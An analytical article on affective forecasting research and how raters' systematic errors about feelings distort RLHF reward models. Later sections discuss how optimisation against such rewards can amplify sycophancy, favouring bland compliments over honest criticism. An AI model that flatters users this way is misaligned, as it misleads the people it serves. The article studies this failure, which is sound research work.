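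The other objections change the averages more. When Wilson and Gilbert removed conditions designed to reduce the bias, the estimate for delayed questions about an event rose from 0.37 to 0.53 and became reliably different from zero. When they recoded four of the seven studies with immediate questions about an event, that estimate rose from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. In one of the recoded studies, students about to take a spring-break holiday overestimated both their pleasant and their unpleasant feelings. Wilson and Gilbert counted both as impact bias, treating the holiday as a good event for the pleasant feelings and a bad event for the unpleasant ones. Levine and colleagues objected that Wilson and Gilbert did this for only one study, although many other events in the analysis also bring mixed feelings.

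Even with the recoded figures, the overestimate was reliably larger when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay than when they asked about the event immediately (p = 0.03). The disagreement is therefore mainly about how well people predict their feelings about an event. When researchers ask immediately, the average error ranges from zero to a medium-sized overestimate, depending on whose coding one accepts.

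Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that misreading the general question might be a form of focalism, since people who expect an event to matter a lot will think of little else. But in Levine and colleagues' data, students who rated the election as more important were not reliably more likely to misread the question. The two extra questions before the exam also didn't make students expect to think less about their grade. Both findings count against focalism as the explanation, though they don't show what else the extra questions did.

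Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness some time later. Levine and colleagues agree that people adapt faster and think about the event less often than they expect. They also found that clearer questions reduce this bias but don't remove it. Their 2012 experiments measured feelings at one point in time, so they didn't test for durability bias.

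Whether accurate forecasts about the event are good enough depends on what the forecast is for. Levine and colleagues point out that parents who have lost a child may feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think about it. They add that nobody would advise these parents to let their other children play in traffic because their average mood has recovered. For such decisions, the strength of the feeling matters more than how much of the day it fills. But if the aim is to add up feelings over time, as in Kahneman's formula for total utility, the time spent feeling them matters just as much. Suppose Ruth correctly predicts how pleased she will be whenever she thinks about her laptop, but expects to think about it for two hours a day and does so for ten minutes. She has overestimated its contribution to her happiness twelvefold.

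### Strength, frequency and duration

Later studies measured these features separately. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, studied 643 students who received an exam grade and 706 US citizens after the 2016 presidential election. Participants predicted the strength of their emotions more accurately than how often they would feel them or how the event would affect their mood. Their overestimates of the effect on mood also grew as time passed. In three further experiments, people misjudged the strength of their emotions when the event came to seem more or less important after the forecast, and misjudged the frequency when they thought about the event more or less often.

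Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Using Emotion to Guide Decisions*, followed 178 medical students through the process that assigns American graduates to hospitals for their training. Before they knew the result, the students predicted how they would feel one evening in the following week, depending on whether they got their first, second, third or a lower choice. On such an evening, they reported how they did feel:

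| | Predicted | Reported | Average size of a student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How intensely happy about the result (1 to 9) | 7.64 | 7.53 | 0.89 |
| How frequently happy about it that day (1 to 9) | 7.27 | 7.00 | 1.12 |
| Share of the day in a happy mood (0 to 10) | 6.93 | 6.21 | 1.62 |

The students overestimated frequency and duration but not intensity. The last column shows the size of each error regardless of direction, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. The ranking is the same. Errors on the third scale look somewhat larger than they are because that scale is longer, but dividing each error by the length of its scale doesn't change the ranking.

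The study tests duration less well than it seems to, because the questions about intensity and frequency mentioned the result, while the question about duration asked about general mood. The extra error on duration could therefore come from the already known difference between general and specific questions. The study also covered only one day, soon after the students received their results, which 95 percent of them considered positive. They made larger errors about programmes they had ranked lower, so people may be worse at predicting their reactions to disappointments.

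The students said that when they ranked the hospitals, they had relied more on the expected intensity of their feelings than on frequency or duration. Those who had predicted intensity more accurately were also more satisfied with their programme three months in. So were those who had predicted frequency less accurately, which Carlson and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that optimists might both expect to be happy often and end up satisfied, which is plausible.

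### The right level and the right order

Psychologists measure the accuracy of forecasts in two ways. Absolute accuracy is how close predicted feelings are to experienced ones in level. Relative accuracy is how well predictions put people or events in the right order, whatever their level. Suppose three people predict how upset they will be about failing a driving test, on a scale from 0 to 10, and consider two ways it could turn out:

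| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Felt, first case | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Felt, second case | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

In the first case, everyone overestimates their distress by three points, but the forecasts rank people correctly, and the correlation between predicted and felt distress is 1. In the second, the average forecast is right, but Ana, who expected to be the most upset, is the least upset, and the correlation is −0.5. Studies that compare only averages would find a large bias in the first case and none in the second.

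The exam study found something like the second case, though less severe. Students' average predicted happiness about the grade almost exactly matched their average actual happiness, but the correlation between the two across students was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues attribute the low correlation partly to the question, because "a lower grade than you expect" could mean anything from a slightly worse mark to a fail.

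Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data of 16 studies, in which 1,074 participants had each forecast their feelings about an event and later reported them. They found that the forecasts were more accurate when judged by people's position in the group than by average levels, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* Gosling gives the example of a clinic that tells people the results of their HIV tests. Its staff may know that most clients will be less upset by a positive result than they expect, but they can still use the clients' forecasts to decide who should see a counsellor.

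Levine and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.28 between forecasts and feelings in the reanalysis. If both follow a bell-shaped distribution, then of two randomly chosen people, the one who predicts more distress will be more distressed about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The clinic would therefore do better than chance if it used forecasts to decide who sees the counsellor, but it would still send many of the wrong people.

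A correlation across people between predicted and actual feelings can also come from temperament, because cheerful people tend to predict that they will feel good and usually do, whatever happens. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, separated this from real foresight. For a week, 209 people in Australia predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100, and reported their current feelings up to nine times a day. People whose forecasts of positive feelings were on average 10 points higher than other people's felt about 8 points better. But when someone's forecast for a day was 10 points above their own usual forecast, they felt only 2.6 points better than usual. The results for negative feelings were similar. People could predict which of their days would be better, but much less accurately than the comparison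 between people suggests.

Relative accuracy was higher for particular events. Each morning in a second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel, and in the evening they reported how it had. When they expected an event to feel one point worse than usual on a five-point scale, it felt about half a point worse. It seems to be easier to predict which unpleasant event will be worst than which day will be. Even so, people can completely miss differences between events, like the women who expected rejection by one judge to hurt as much as rejection by three.

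### Ordinary days and particular emotions

Moeck and colleagues conclude that people's errors in daily life are small, and most of their results support this. People overestimated the next day's positive feelings by about 3 points out of 100 and its negative feelings by about 6, compared with the reports they made during the day. They expected the unpleasant events to be worse than they were by only 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Forecasts for a whole week were much less accurate. People predicted an average of 39.7 for negative feelings but reported 23.7, so their predictions were about two-thirds too high.

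Small errors in predicting tomorrow's feelings don't imply small errors for rare or important events, but some evidence suggests that errors are about as large for major events as for ordinary ones. In *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Mathony and Messerli (2022) divided studies collected by Levine and colleagues into those on life-changing experiences and those on ordinary events such as football games. The average error was about 0.71 for life-changing experiences and 0.70 for ordinary events, but only four studies were in the first group, compared with 44 in the second. Mathony and Messerli also kept only studies of general happiness, where the disputed mismatch between questions is most likely, so their figures don't establish how large the error is in either group.

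The direction of the error depends on the kind of feeling. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and Dimensional Approaches to Affective Forecasting Errors*, reviewed recent studies of how strongly people expect to feel. Of the 21 results they list for negative feelings, 16 were overestimates and two were underestimates. Of the 17 for positive feelings, six were overestimates and six were underestimates. Some of those underestimates reflect the same error as overestimates of negative feelings, since people who overestimate their misery after losing an election also underestimate their joy. Patel and Urry selected studies from only a few years, and these counts do not reflect the size of each error.

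Patel and Urry mainly asked whether people predict a single emotion, such as fear, better than a broad state, such as feeling bad. They concluded that nobody had tested this properly, and that researchers had mostly studied intense emotions and neglected quiet ones such as contentment. Moeck and colleagues have since found that overestimation depends on the emotion. Before unpleasant events, people overestimated how bored, embarrassed, anxious and angry they would be, but not how sad or disgusted. In forecasts for the next day, they overestimated excitement and enthusiasm but not calm or relaxation.

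The measured error also depends on when people report how they felt. Moeck and colleagues found that the people in Australia had overestimated their negative feelings by about 6 points compared with their reports during the day, but not at all compared with their reports that evening about the day as a whole. In the evening, people remembered the day as more unpleasant than they had reported during it, and this happened to match what they had predicted the night before. Forecasts can therefore agree well with what people later say about an experience and still overstate how it felt at the time.

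## When does a forecasting error change what a reward model learns?

Engineers fit a reward model to choices between answers, so what matters most is whether forecasts put those answers in the right order. Forecasts can do this even if they are all too high, and can fail to do it even if they are right on average. The size of a forecasting error therefore doesn't determine whether it barely affects training or makes the chatbot worse. Four simple cases show the difference. They use illustrative numbers and assume that training should improve what people actually feel, along with usefulness where an answer has both.

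### More ratings do not correct a shared error

Suppose raters choose between answers A and B according to how they expect each one to make the user feel. Write f for the predicted feeling and e for the experienced one. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s · [f(A) − f(B)])

where s is a positive number that sets how consistently raters pick the answer with the higher forecast. As comparisons pile up, the share of raters who pick A settles at this probability, and the reward model fits the data best when

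r(A) − r(B) = s · [f(A) − f(B)]

This equation does not include the experienced feelings e(A) and e(B), so the reward model converges on the forecast. More comparisons of the same kind only make its estimate of the forecast more precise.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the arithmetic for a different shared error. They suspect that raters under strain may come to favour comforting answers, though they have no direct evidence of this. Suppose a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward difference is log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, instead of zero. With 100 ratings, chance alone moves the split by about five points, so nobody would notice the three-point error. With 10,000 ratings, chance moves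 it by only half a point, so the reward model learns a difference close to 0.12.

The extra ratings didn't help because forecasting errors are not independent mistakes that average out to zero. Most people overestimate how long a disappointment will last. Checking whether raters agree doesn't help either, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other. The standard formula doesn't account for such mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula usually has one fixed parameter for reliability (s in the equations above), which treats every mistake as uniform noise.

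### Case 1: every feeling inflated by the same factor

Suppose raters overestimate every feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, by the same factor k. Then f(A) − f(B) = k · [e(A) − e(B)]. The better answer still gets the higher score, and all score differences are k times too large.

This still affects the chatbot, because training weighs the reward against a penalty for leaving the starting model. The chatbot that strikes the ideal balance gives each answer a probability proportional to

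π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where β is the price of moving away. Replacing r with k · r gives exp(k · r/β), which equals exp(r/(β/k)). Training therefore acts as if someone had divided the penalty by k. Take two answers that start out equally likely, with a true reward difference of 1 and β = 1. The chatbot should end up giving the better one 73 percent of the time. If k is 2, it gives it 88 percent of the time, exactly as if β had been 0.5.

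A weaker penalty would be an improvement if the reward model were otherwise perfect, but it also lets the chatbot drift further towards unusual answers, where the reward model's other errors are likely to be larger.

Normalising the reward removes the factor. The method in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) subtracts the mean reward of a set of answers and divides by their standard deviation. Since k multiplies all three quantities, it cancels:

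(k·r − k·mean) / (k·sd) = (r − mean) / sd

Engineers can also cancel k without meaning to. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that they often adjust β during training to keep the chatbot at a chosen distance from its starting point. If rewards double, β doubles too, and training produces the same chatbot.

But when all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, most of the difference between their scores is noise, and normalising magnifies it by dividing by a small standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers in a test with a Bradley-Terry style reward. The opposite error, a k below 1, can also cause trouble without changing the order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training slows down when a chatbot's answers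 all get similar rewards.

An experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) supports the idea that errors do little damage when they preserve the order of the ratings. A systematic shift in the ratings hardly changed reward models' performance on two benchmarks. When ratings were replaced at random, accuracy on one benchmark was 0.80 with a quarter of them replaced and 0.53 with all of them replaced, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Noise does harm when the amount of data is fixed, even though more data can correct for it.

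Case 1 is probably rare in its pure form. Gilbert and colleagues found much larger overestimates for bad events than for good ones, so k is unlikely to be the same for pleasure and pain.

### Case 2: the same duration assumed for everything

Ruth asks a chatbot how to brighten a dull week. Answer A suggests a concert, which would give her a pleasure of 8 for one day. Answer B suggests a good novel, which would give her a pleasure of 4 for four days. Her total pleasure over time would be 8 from A and 16 from B.

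A rater who assumes that both pleasures last five days sees 40 against 20. With s = 0.1, the rater picks A with probability sigmoid(2) = 0.88, while choices based on experience would give sigmoid(−0.8) = 0.31. Other mistakes about duration have quite different effects:

| Basis of the choice | Total for A | Total for B | P(A preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 8 | 16 | 0.31 |
| Five days assumed for both | 40 | 20 | 0.88 |
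| Two days assumed for both | 16 | 8 | 0.69 |
| Both durations overestimated fivefold | 40 | 80 | 0.02 |

The rater who assumes two days for both makes no error on average, since the forecasts and the experiences both add up to 24, yet prefers the wrong answer. The rater who multiplies both durations by five has a severe durability bias but almost always picks the right one. Treating different durations as equal reverses the order whenever A is more intense than B, but by a smaller factor than B outlasts A. Here A is twice as intense and B lasts four times as long.

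Nobody seems to have measured how long raters assume feelings last. But two findings suggest that people give duration too little weight. The women who applied for a job in Gilbert's laboratory didn't foresee that they would recover from one kind of rejection sooner than from the other, and the medical students whom Carlson and colleagues followed said they had relied more on intensity than on duration.

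### Case 3: feelings weighed against usefulness

Ruth shows the chatbot a draft job application. Frank criticism would help her by 4 and hurt her by 2, so its value is +2. A bland compliment would have a value of 0. If the rater expects the criticism to hurt by 6, its value appears to be 4 − 6 = −2, which is worse than the compliment. With s = 1, the probability that the rater prefers the criticism falls from 0.88 to 0.12.

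This rater inflates every feeling by the same factor, 3, as in Case 1. This was harmless there because only feelings counted. When something else counts too, inflating the feelings gives them too much weight relative to it. The rater ranks the criticism lower once the factor exceeds 4/2 = 2, and normalising the reward afterwards can't fix this, because the reward model has learned only the sum.

A factor of 3 is plausible, since the women rejected for the job overestimated the immediate drop in their happiness by about that factor or more. Even if people accurately predict how intensely an event will hurt, as Levine and colleagues argue, they will overestimate the total hurt if they overestimate how often they will think about the event.

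The error counts against honest feedback, bad news, refusals, and advice to do something unpleasant now for a later benefit. It is one possible source of sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest two others in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*: raters may favour answers that feel supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief.

### Case 4: too much weight on what stands out

Focalism can be written as a wrong set of weights. Suppose Ruth asks which of two flats to rent. On a scale from 0 to 10, flat A scores 9 for its view and 3 for its commute, and flat B scores 3 and 7. Once she lives there, the view accounts for a fifth of her contentment and the commute for the rest:

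A: 0.2 · 9 + 0.8 · 3 = 4.2

B: 0.2 · 3 + 0.8 · 7 = 6.2

A rater who pictures the view and gives it a weight of 0.7 scores A at 7.2 and B at 4.2. A scores higher than B only when the weight on the view exceeds 0.4. Midwestern students made this kind of mistake when they gave too much weight to California's weather in guessing how satisfied Californians were.

A rater's mistake affects more than the comparison in which it occurs, because a reward model learns which features go with being preferred and uses them to score answers no rater has seen. If raters overweight views, the model will overrate every flat with a view. It may also exaggerate the raters' mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models that stand in for human judges, using pairs of answers built to isolate particular surface features. The models' preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4 percent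 of the evaluations.

The chatbot can also influence what stands out. It can describe the view at length and the commute in half a sentence without saying anything false. If that makes raters give the view more weight, training will reward the description as well as the flat.

### Why training finds the overestimated answers

So far the answers have been fixed, but during training the chatbot changes them to get higher scores. This favours answers whose forecasts are too high, even when forecasts are right on average. Suppose every available answer would give Ruth an experienced feeling of 5, but the forecast is 2 points too high for half the answers and 2 points too low for the rest. If a system draws four answers at random and shows her the one with the highest forecast, that answer has a 15 in 16 chance of being overrated. The forecast for the chosen answer averages 6.75, but she still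 feels 5. Researchers on decision-making call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how it arises whenever someone fits a model and then optimises against it.

A theorem by Shapira and colleagues makes it possible to say when this selection leaves users worse off. They prove it for any measurable property of answers and apply it to sycophancy, but it works equally well for experienced feelings. When the penalty is strong, so that training changes the chatbot only a little, the average of a property g changes by approximately

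Cov(g, r) / β

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers to a prompt. Let the reward equal the forecast, and write the forecast as e + b, the experienced feeling plus an error. Then

change in experienced feeling ≈ [Var(e) + Cov(e, b)] / β

change in forecasting error ≈ [Var(b) + Cov(e, b)] / β

Because a variance is never negative, training improves experienced feelings and also raises the average overestimate if the errors are unrelated to answer quality. Experienced feelings get worse only if overestimates tend to be largest for the worst answers, and this tendency is strong enough to outweigh Var(e).

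Case 2 meets that condition. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to suggest the concert or the novel, and training uses the five-day forecasts with s = 0.1 and β = 1, it ends up suggesting the concert 88 percent of the time. The average forecast rises from 30 to about 38, while the average experienced total falls from 12 to about 9.

Harder training can also raise the true reward at first and then lower it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, in which a flawed score overrates two poor outputs that are rare at first. The average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 as probability moves to good outputs, then drops to 0.40 as the poor ones become dominant. Picking the best-scoring of n samples instead raises the true reward to about 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10 as n grows.

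Real reward models show the early part of this pattern. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of samples made a chatbot more sycophantic, while on the others it made the chatbot less so. This confirms that the difference in average score predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls. The experiment does not show how much of that difference comes from overestimating how much being corrected hurts.

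Testing the reward model on new ratings may not reveal the problem, because new raters make the same forecasts. Even a test with perfect ratings could miss serious errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on the available data but badly wrong about the option it ranks highest, so none of the promised benefit is real. The penalty for moving away from the starting model offers some protection, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that it fails when the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

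### Do small mistakes about people stay small?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, which requires a model of how people act on their wants. That model is always somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this more general version of the problem, asking how wrong the inferred reward can be as a result.

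They proved a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. In the pessimistic one, a tiny change in the assumed behaviour can make the inferred reward about as wrong as it could be. But the proof needs a very contrived person, who overvalues exactly the actions that happen to be in the data and nothing right next to them. The optimistic result is a bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

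The KL divergence measures how much people's actual behaviour differs from the assumed behaviour, given the same true reward. If the model of people improves, the bound tightens in proportion.

The bound rests on two assumptions. The first is that only one reward fits the person's behaviour when the learner uses the correct model of that person. The second is that both the true and the assumed behaviour are "strongly log-concave" in the reward, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, this means that choices keep responding to changes in the reward, always in a consistent direction. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks the second assumption, in which moving up is the best action when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

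Exaggeration generally meets these assumptions, as long as rewards stay within a limited range and engineers hold the average score constant, because a rater who predicts three times the actual hurt still reacts more to a larger one. Insensitivity does not meet them. The rater in Case 2 assumes five days whatever the true duration is, so the choices contain no information about duration. Many different rewards then fit the choices equally well, and c is zero. Immune neglect, as in the job study, also looks like a form of insensitivity.

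Even where the bound holds, it may be too loose to help. In Case 3, the rater picks the criticism with probability 0.12 where the assumed model gives 0.88, a KL divergence of about 1.5. The most favourable c that the Bradley-Terry formula allows over this range is about 0.1. The bound then limits the error in the reward difference to 5.4. The true difference is only 2, so the bound allows the reversal that occurs. Forecasting errors aren't small, though they are far less contrived than the errors of the person in the pessimistic proof.

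The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. Ten people played a game where they had to land a spacecraft, and they tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers moved their assumed model of the players closer to how they really played, they inferred the landing pad's position more accurately. But the researchers knew where the pad was and could model the players from their recorded moves. We can't tell from a rater's choices whether she overestimates how much criticism will hurt or thinks that hurt matters more, so any correction needs other evidence, such as later reports from users.

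Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that the distance between two rewards is a poor guide to whether it is safe to optimise one in place of the other. For example, doubling a reward difference of 10 is an error of 10 but changes no ranking, while an error of 0.2 can reverse a ranking by turning a difference of +0.1 into −0.1. The smaller error does little harm by itself, but normalising the reward could magnify it. They also criticise the assumption that a single reward fits best, which most real problems violate.

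If we judge a learned reward by whether it gets the order right, the results resemble the contrast between Cases 1 and 2. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that the usual model of noisy choice is guaranteed to recover the right order only if it is wrong about nothing except how noisy people are. Case 1 is a mistake of this kind, because k only multiplies s. Their later work shows that even a slight mistake about how heavily people discount the future can produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one. Hong and colleagues had earlier found a reassuring bound for the same mistake, but only by assuming a unique reward. These results don't carry over directly to raters, who compare finished answers rather than make a series of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) nevertheless describes similar implications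 for RLHF.

### Errors that do no harm

Getting the order wrong is not always harmful, either. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by what they do to the course of training. In the simplest version of their setting, training changes an answer's log-odds-like score, the logit, at the rate

π(y) · [r(y) − average reward]

where π(y) is the answer's current probability. An answer's logit rises while the answer scores above the chatbot's current average, and the logits of common answers move faster than those of rare ones. A rare answer can therefore lose probability even though it scores above the average, because the logit of a common answer with a lower score is rising faster.

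Suppose the chatbot has three ways to respond to Ruth's application, and raters again expect three times the true hurt:

| Response | Starting share | Experienced value | Forecast value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland compliment | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Frank criticism | 20% | +2 | −2 |
| Insult | 10% | −4 | −12 |
| Average | | 0 | −1.6 |

The forecast for the insult is off by 8 points, twice the error for the criticism. The larger error is close to harmless because the insult is below average either way, so training suppresses it. The smaller error matters more because it moves the criticism, the best response, from above the average to below it. The error on the insult still has some effect, since it lowers the average and makes the compliment look better by comparison.

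An error in the reward can even help a chatbot learn. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, a chatbot's best answer was worth 1, a mediocre but more common answer was worth 0.8, and all others were worth −1. Trained on these true rewards, the chatbot first settled on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, it went straight to the best one. Similarly, raters who overestimate how much a blunt but fairly useful reply will hurt might help a chatbot find a tactful one sooner, as long as they don't also overestimate how much the tactful one will hurt.

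Errors on very unlikely answers also matter little in this theory, but the guarantee by Shang and colleagues covers a fixed period of training, and the longer that period, the rarer the answer must be at the start. A badly overrated answer that the chatbot almost never gives may therefore be safe to ignore in a short training run but not in a long one. Training length also accounts for the apparent conflict with the example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, where rare outputs eventually took over.

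The proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified model and exact calculations of each training step. To see whether the theory helps in practice, Shang and colleagues changed the usual accuracy test for reward models so that it no longer counts a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the chatbot's average. They then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The new test was usually better than the old one at predicting which reward model would bring the largest improvement, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. If that model had learned people's forecasting errors, the test would have counted those errors as correct.

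## Do language models that predict feelings make the same errors as people?

When a language model simulates the user, the model makes the affective forecasts instead of a person. Whether its forecasts contain the same errors depends on what it learned from its training text, which describes feelings before, during and after events. Suppose a student writes on a forum that failing her exam would ruin her year. On the day she fails, she posts that she can't stop crying. A month later she writes about her new flatmate and doesn't mention the exam, and two years later she tells a younger student that the month she failed was the worst of her life.

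A model could learn from the student's first and last posts what people believe about failing exams. It would then have a folk theory of emotion, and would overestimate her misery much as she did. It could learn from the posts in between how people actually feel a month after failing, and predict this better than they can. But people who have stopped thinking about an exam rarely say so. Training text therefore probably makes feelings look more lasting than they are, although nobody seems to have measured this.

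Models know a lot about emotions. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81 percent, while people had averaged 56 percent. But a model can do well on these tests by knowing which emotions usually go with which situations, and folk theories contain much of that knowledge.

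Agreement with human raters has the same weakness. In *Emotionally Aligned?*, Hota, Zhang and Jokinen compared models' ratings of the emotions in 11 short stories with those of 106 people. For basic emotions such as joy and fear, the ratings of four models explained 60 to 68 percent of the variation in people's ratings. For anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, the ratings of six models explained 18 to 61 percent. Since these people were reacting to stories, even perfect agreement would show only that the models share readers' expectations.

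In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), experts chose between the emotions a model had inferred from a text and the ones the writer had disclosed, and they slightly favoured the model's. The annotators who checked Bo and colleagues' simulator could have been misled in the same way.

### How good would it feel to win £10?

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) is the most detailed study of how models predict feelings from events. Marks and Vollberg asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose between 20p and £12 in a gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Nine had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. The tenth was a base model, which had only learned from text.

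All ten models rated each amount in a separate prompt. Two of them, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts one after another with their earlier ratings in view, and then all together in one prompt. In the main experiments, Marks and Vollberg ran each model 30 times per condition and fitted a curve to the ratings:

feeling = β · x^ρ

Here x is the amount in pounds, β is the strength of the feeling at £1, and the exponent ρ sets how quickly the feeling grows with the amount. Gains and losses have separate values of β and ρ. If ρ is 1, ten times the money feels ten times as good. If ρ is 0.88, the classic estimate from people's choices between gambles, ten times the money feels 7.6 times as good.

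When the nine post-trained models rated amounts one at a time, their exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, so multiplying the money by ten made the predicted feeling between 1.02 and 2.3 times as strong. At the low end, a model rates every win almost the same.

The exponents rose when the two models could compare amounts. With earlier ratings in view, they were between 0.34 and 0.56, and when the models rated everything together, they were between 0.87 and 0.98. These are the feelings that the fitted curves for Kimi K2.5 imply:

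| How Kimi K2.5 rated the amounts | Win 20p | Win £1 | Win £10 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singly | +13 | +18 | +29 | −23 |
| With earlier ratings in view | +4 | +11 | +40 | −42 |
| All together | +1 | +5 | +42 | −44 |

A language model predicts that winning £10 will feel about twice as good as winning 20p when it rates each amount separately, but more than 40 times as good when it rates the amounts together. Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model rating a single amount can only draw on general associations between winning and happiness, while a model that sees several amounts can spread its ratings across the scale. People show a similar difference between separate and joint evaluation.

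Models differ less from people than ratings made one at a time suggest. The human estimate of 0.88 comes from choices, in which people always compare one amount with another. People who rate a series of gambles also remember the earlier ones, so the fairest comparison is with models that are shown their earlier ratings. Those models' exponents are still low, but much closer to 0.88.

Models also differed from people in how they rated gains and losses. In earlier experiments with the same task, people rated the two about equally strongly. When outcomes were rated singly, β was larger for gains than for losses in eight of the nine post-trained models. The asymmetry was greatest in Gemini 3 Flash, which put wins of £6 or more at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. Llama 3.1 70B was the exception. It rated losses more strongly than gains for small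 amounts, but gains more strongly than losses above about £2. Joint ratings removed the asymmetry in GPT-5 nano and reversed it in Kimi K2.5.

This is roughly the opposite of people's impact bias, which is larger for bad events. Post-training might explain the models' pattern, since it favours agreeable, positive language. But the base model also rated gains more strongly (β = 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses), which suggests that some of the asymmetry comes from the training text. Positive emotion words are more common than negative ones across languages, even though bad events tend to affect people more. Marks and Vollberg treat the evidence from the base model as preliminary because they tested only one base model and used an older version of the prompts.

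Errors like these could change what gets rewarded. Suppose a simulator rates each consequence of advice separately, and a designer adds up the ratings. Advice that wins the user £1 and then loses them £2 would score 18.4 − 17.2 = +1.2 on Kimi K2.5's curves for single ratings, so it would look slightly better than doing nothing. On the curves for joint ratings, it would score 4.6 − 10.8 = −6.2.

Marks and Vollberg repeated the study with rises and falls in share prices and got similar results. Exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for single ratings and 0.98 to 0.99 for joint ratings. They also had the models choose between gambles and sure amounts. Most models usually picked the option with the higher expected value, and they gave losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight of gains, compared with about 2 times in people. A model's ratings of feelings did not reliably explain its choices better than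 the amounts of money did. A model asked to pick the better of two answers may therefore choose one, yet score the user's emotion higher after the other.

We can't tell from the study whether models have an intensity bias. A rating of +13 for winning 20p looks too high, but nobody in the study won 20p and reported how it felt. Marks and Vollberg also asked each model how it would feel itself, whereas a simulator has to predict how a particular user would feel. They asked only about money and only about a single moment, so the study has no evidence on how long models expect a feeling to last.

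### Do models expect things to turn out well?

A simulated user's emotion also depends on what the model expects to happen, so it can contain outcome errors as well as feeling errors. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism in 16 models using 60 scenarios, such as someone taking an exam. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. Their measure is

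skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

with both probabilities in percent. They count a positive skew as optimism. Fourteen models had one, between 4.2 and 16.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

But this formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if success and failure swap places, so it doesn't measure optimism. A model that gave every exam candidate a 70 percent chance of passing and a 30 percent chance of failing would have a skew of 0, even if half of them failed. A positive skew means that the two probabilities add up to more than 100, so the model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names.

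A model used to predict feelings might still overestimate the likelihood of whichever feeling it is asked about, whether relief or disappointment. The error disappeared when the scenario stated the true rate, because the models then repeated it. Post-training lowered the skew in all five pairs of Qwen models that Cho and Koshiyama compared, by 6 to 16 points, but raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its average estimate by only 3.6 points.

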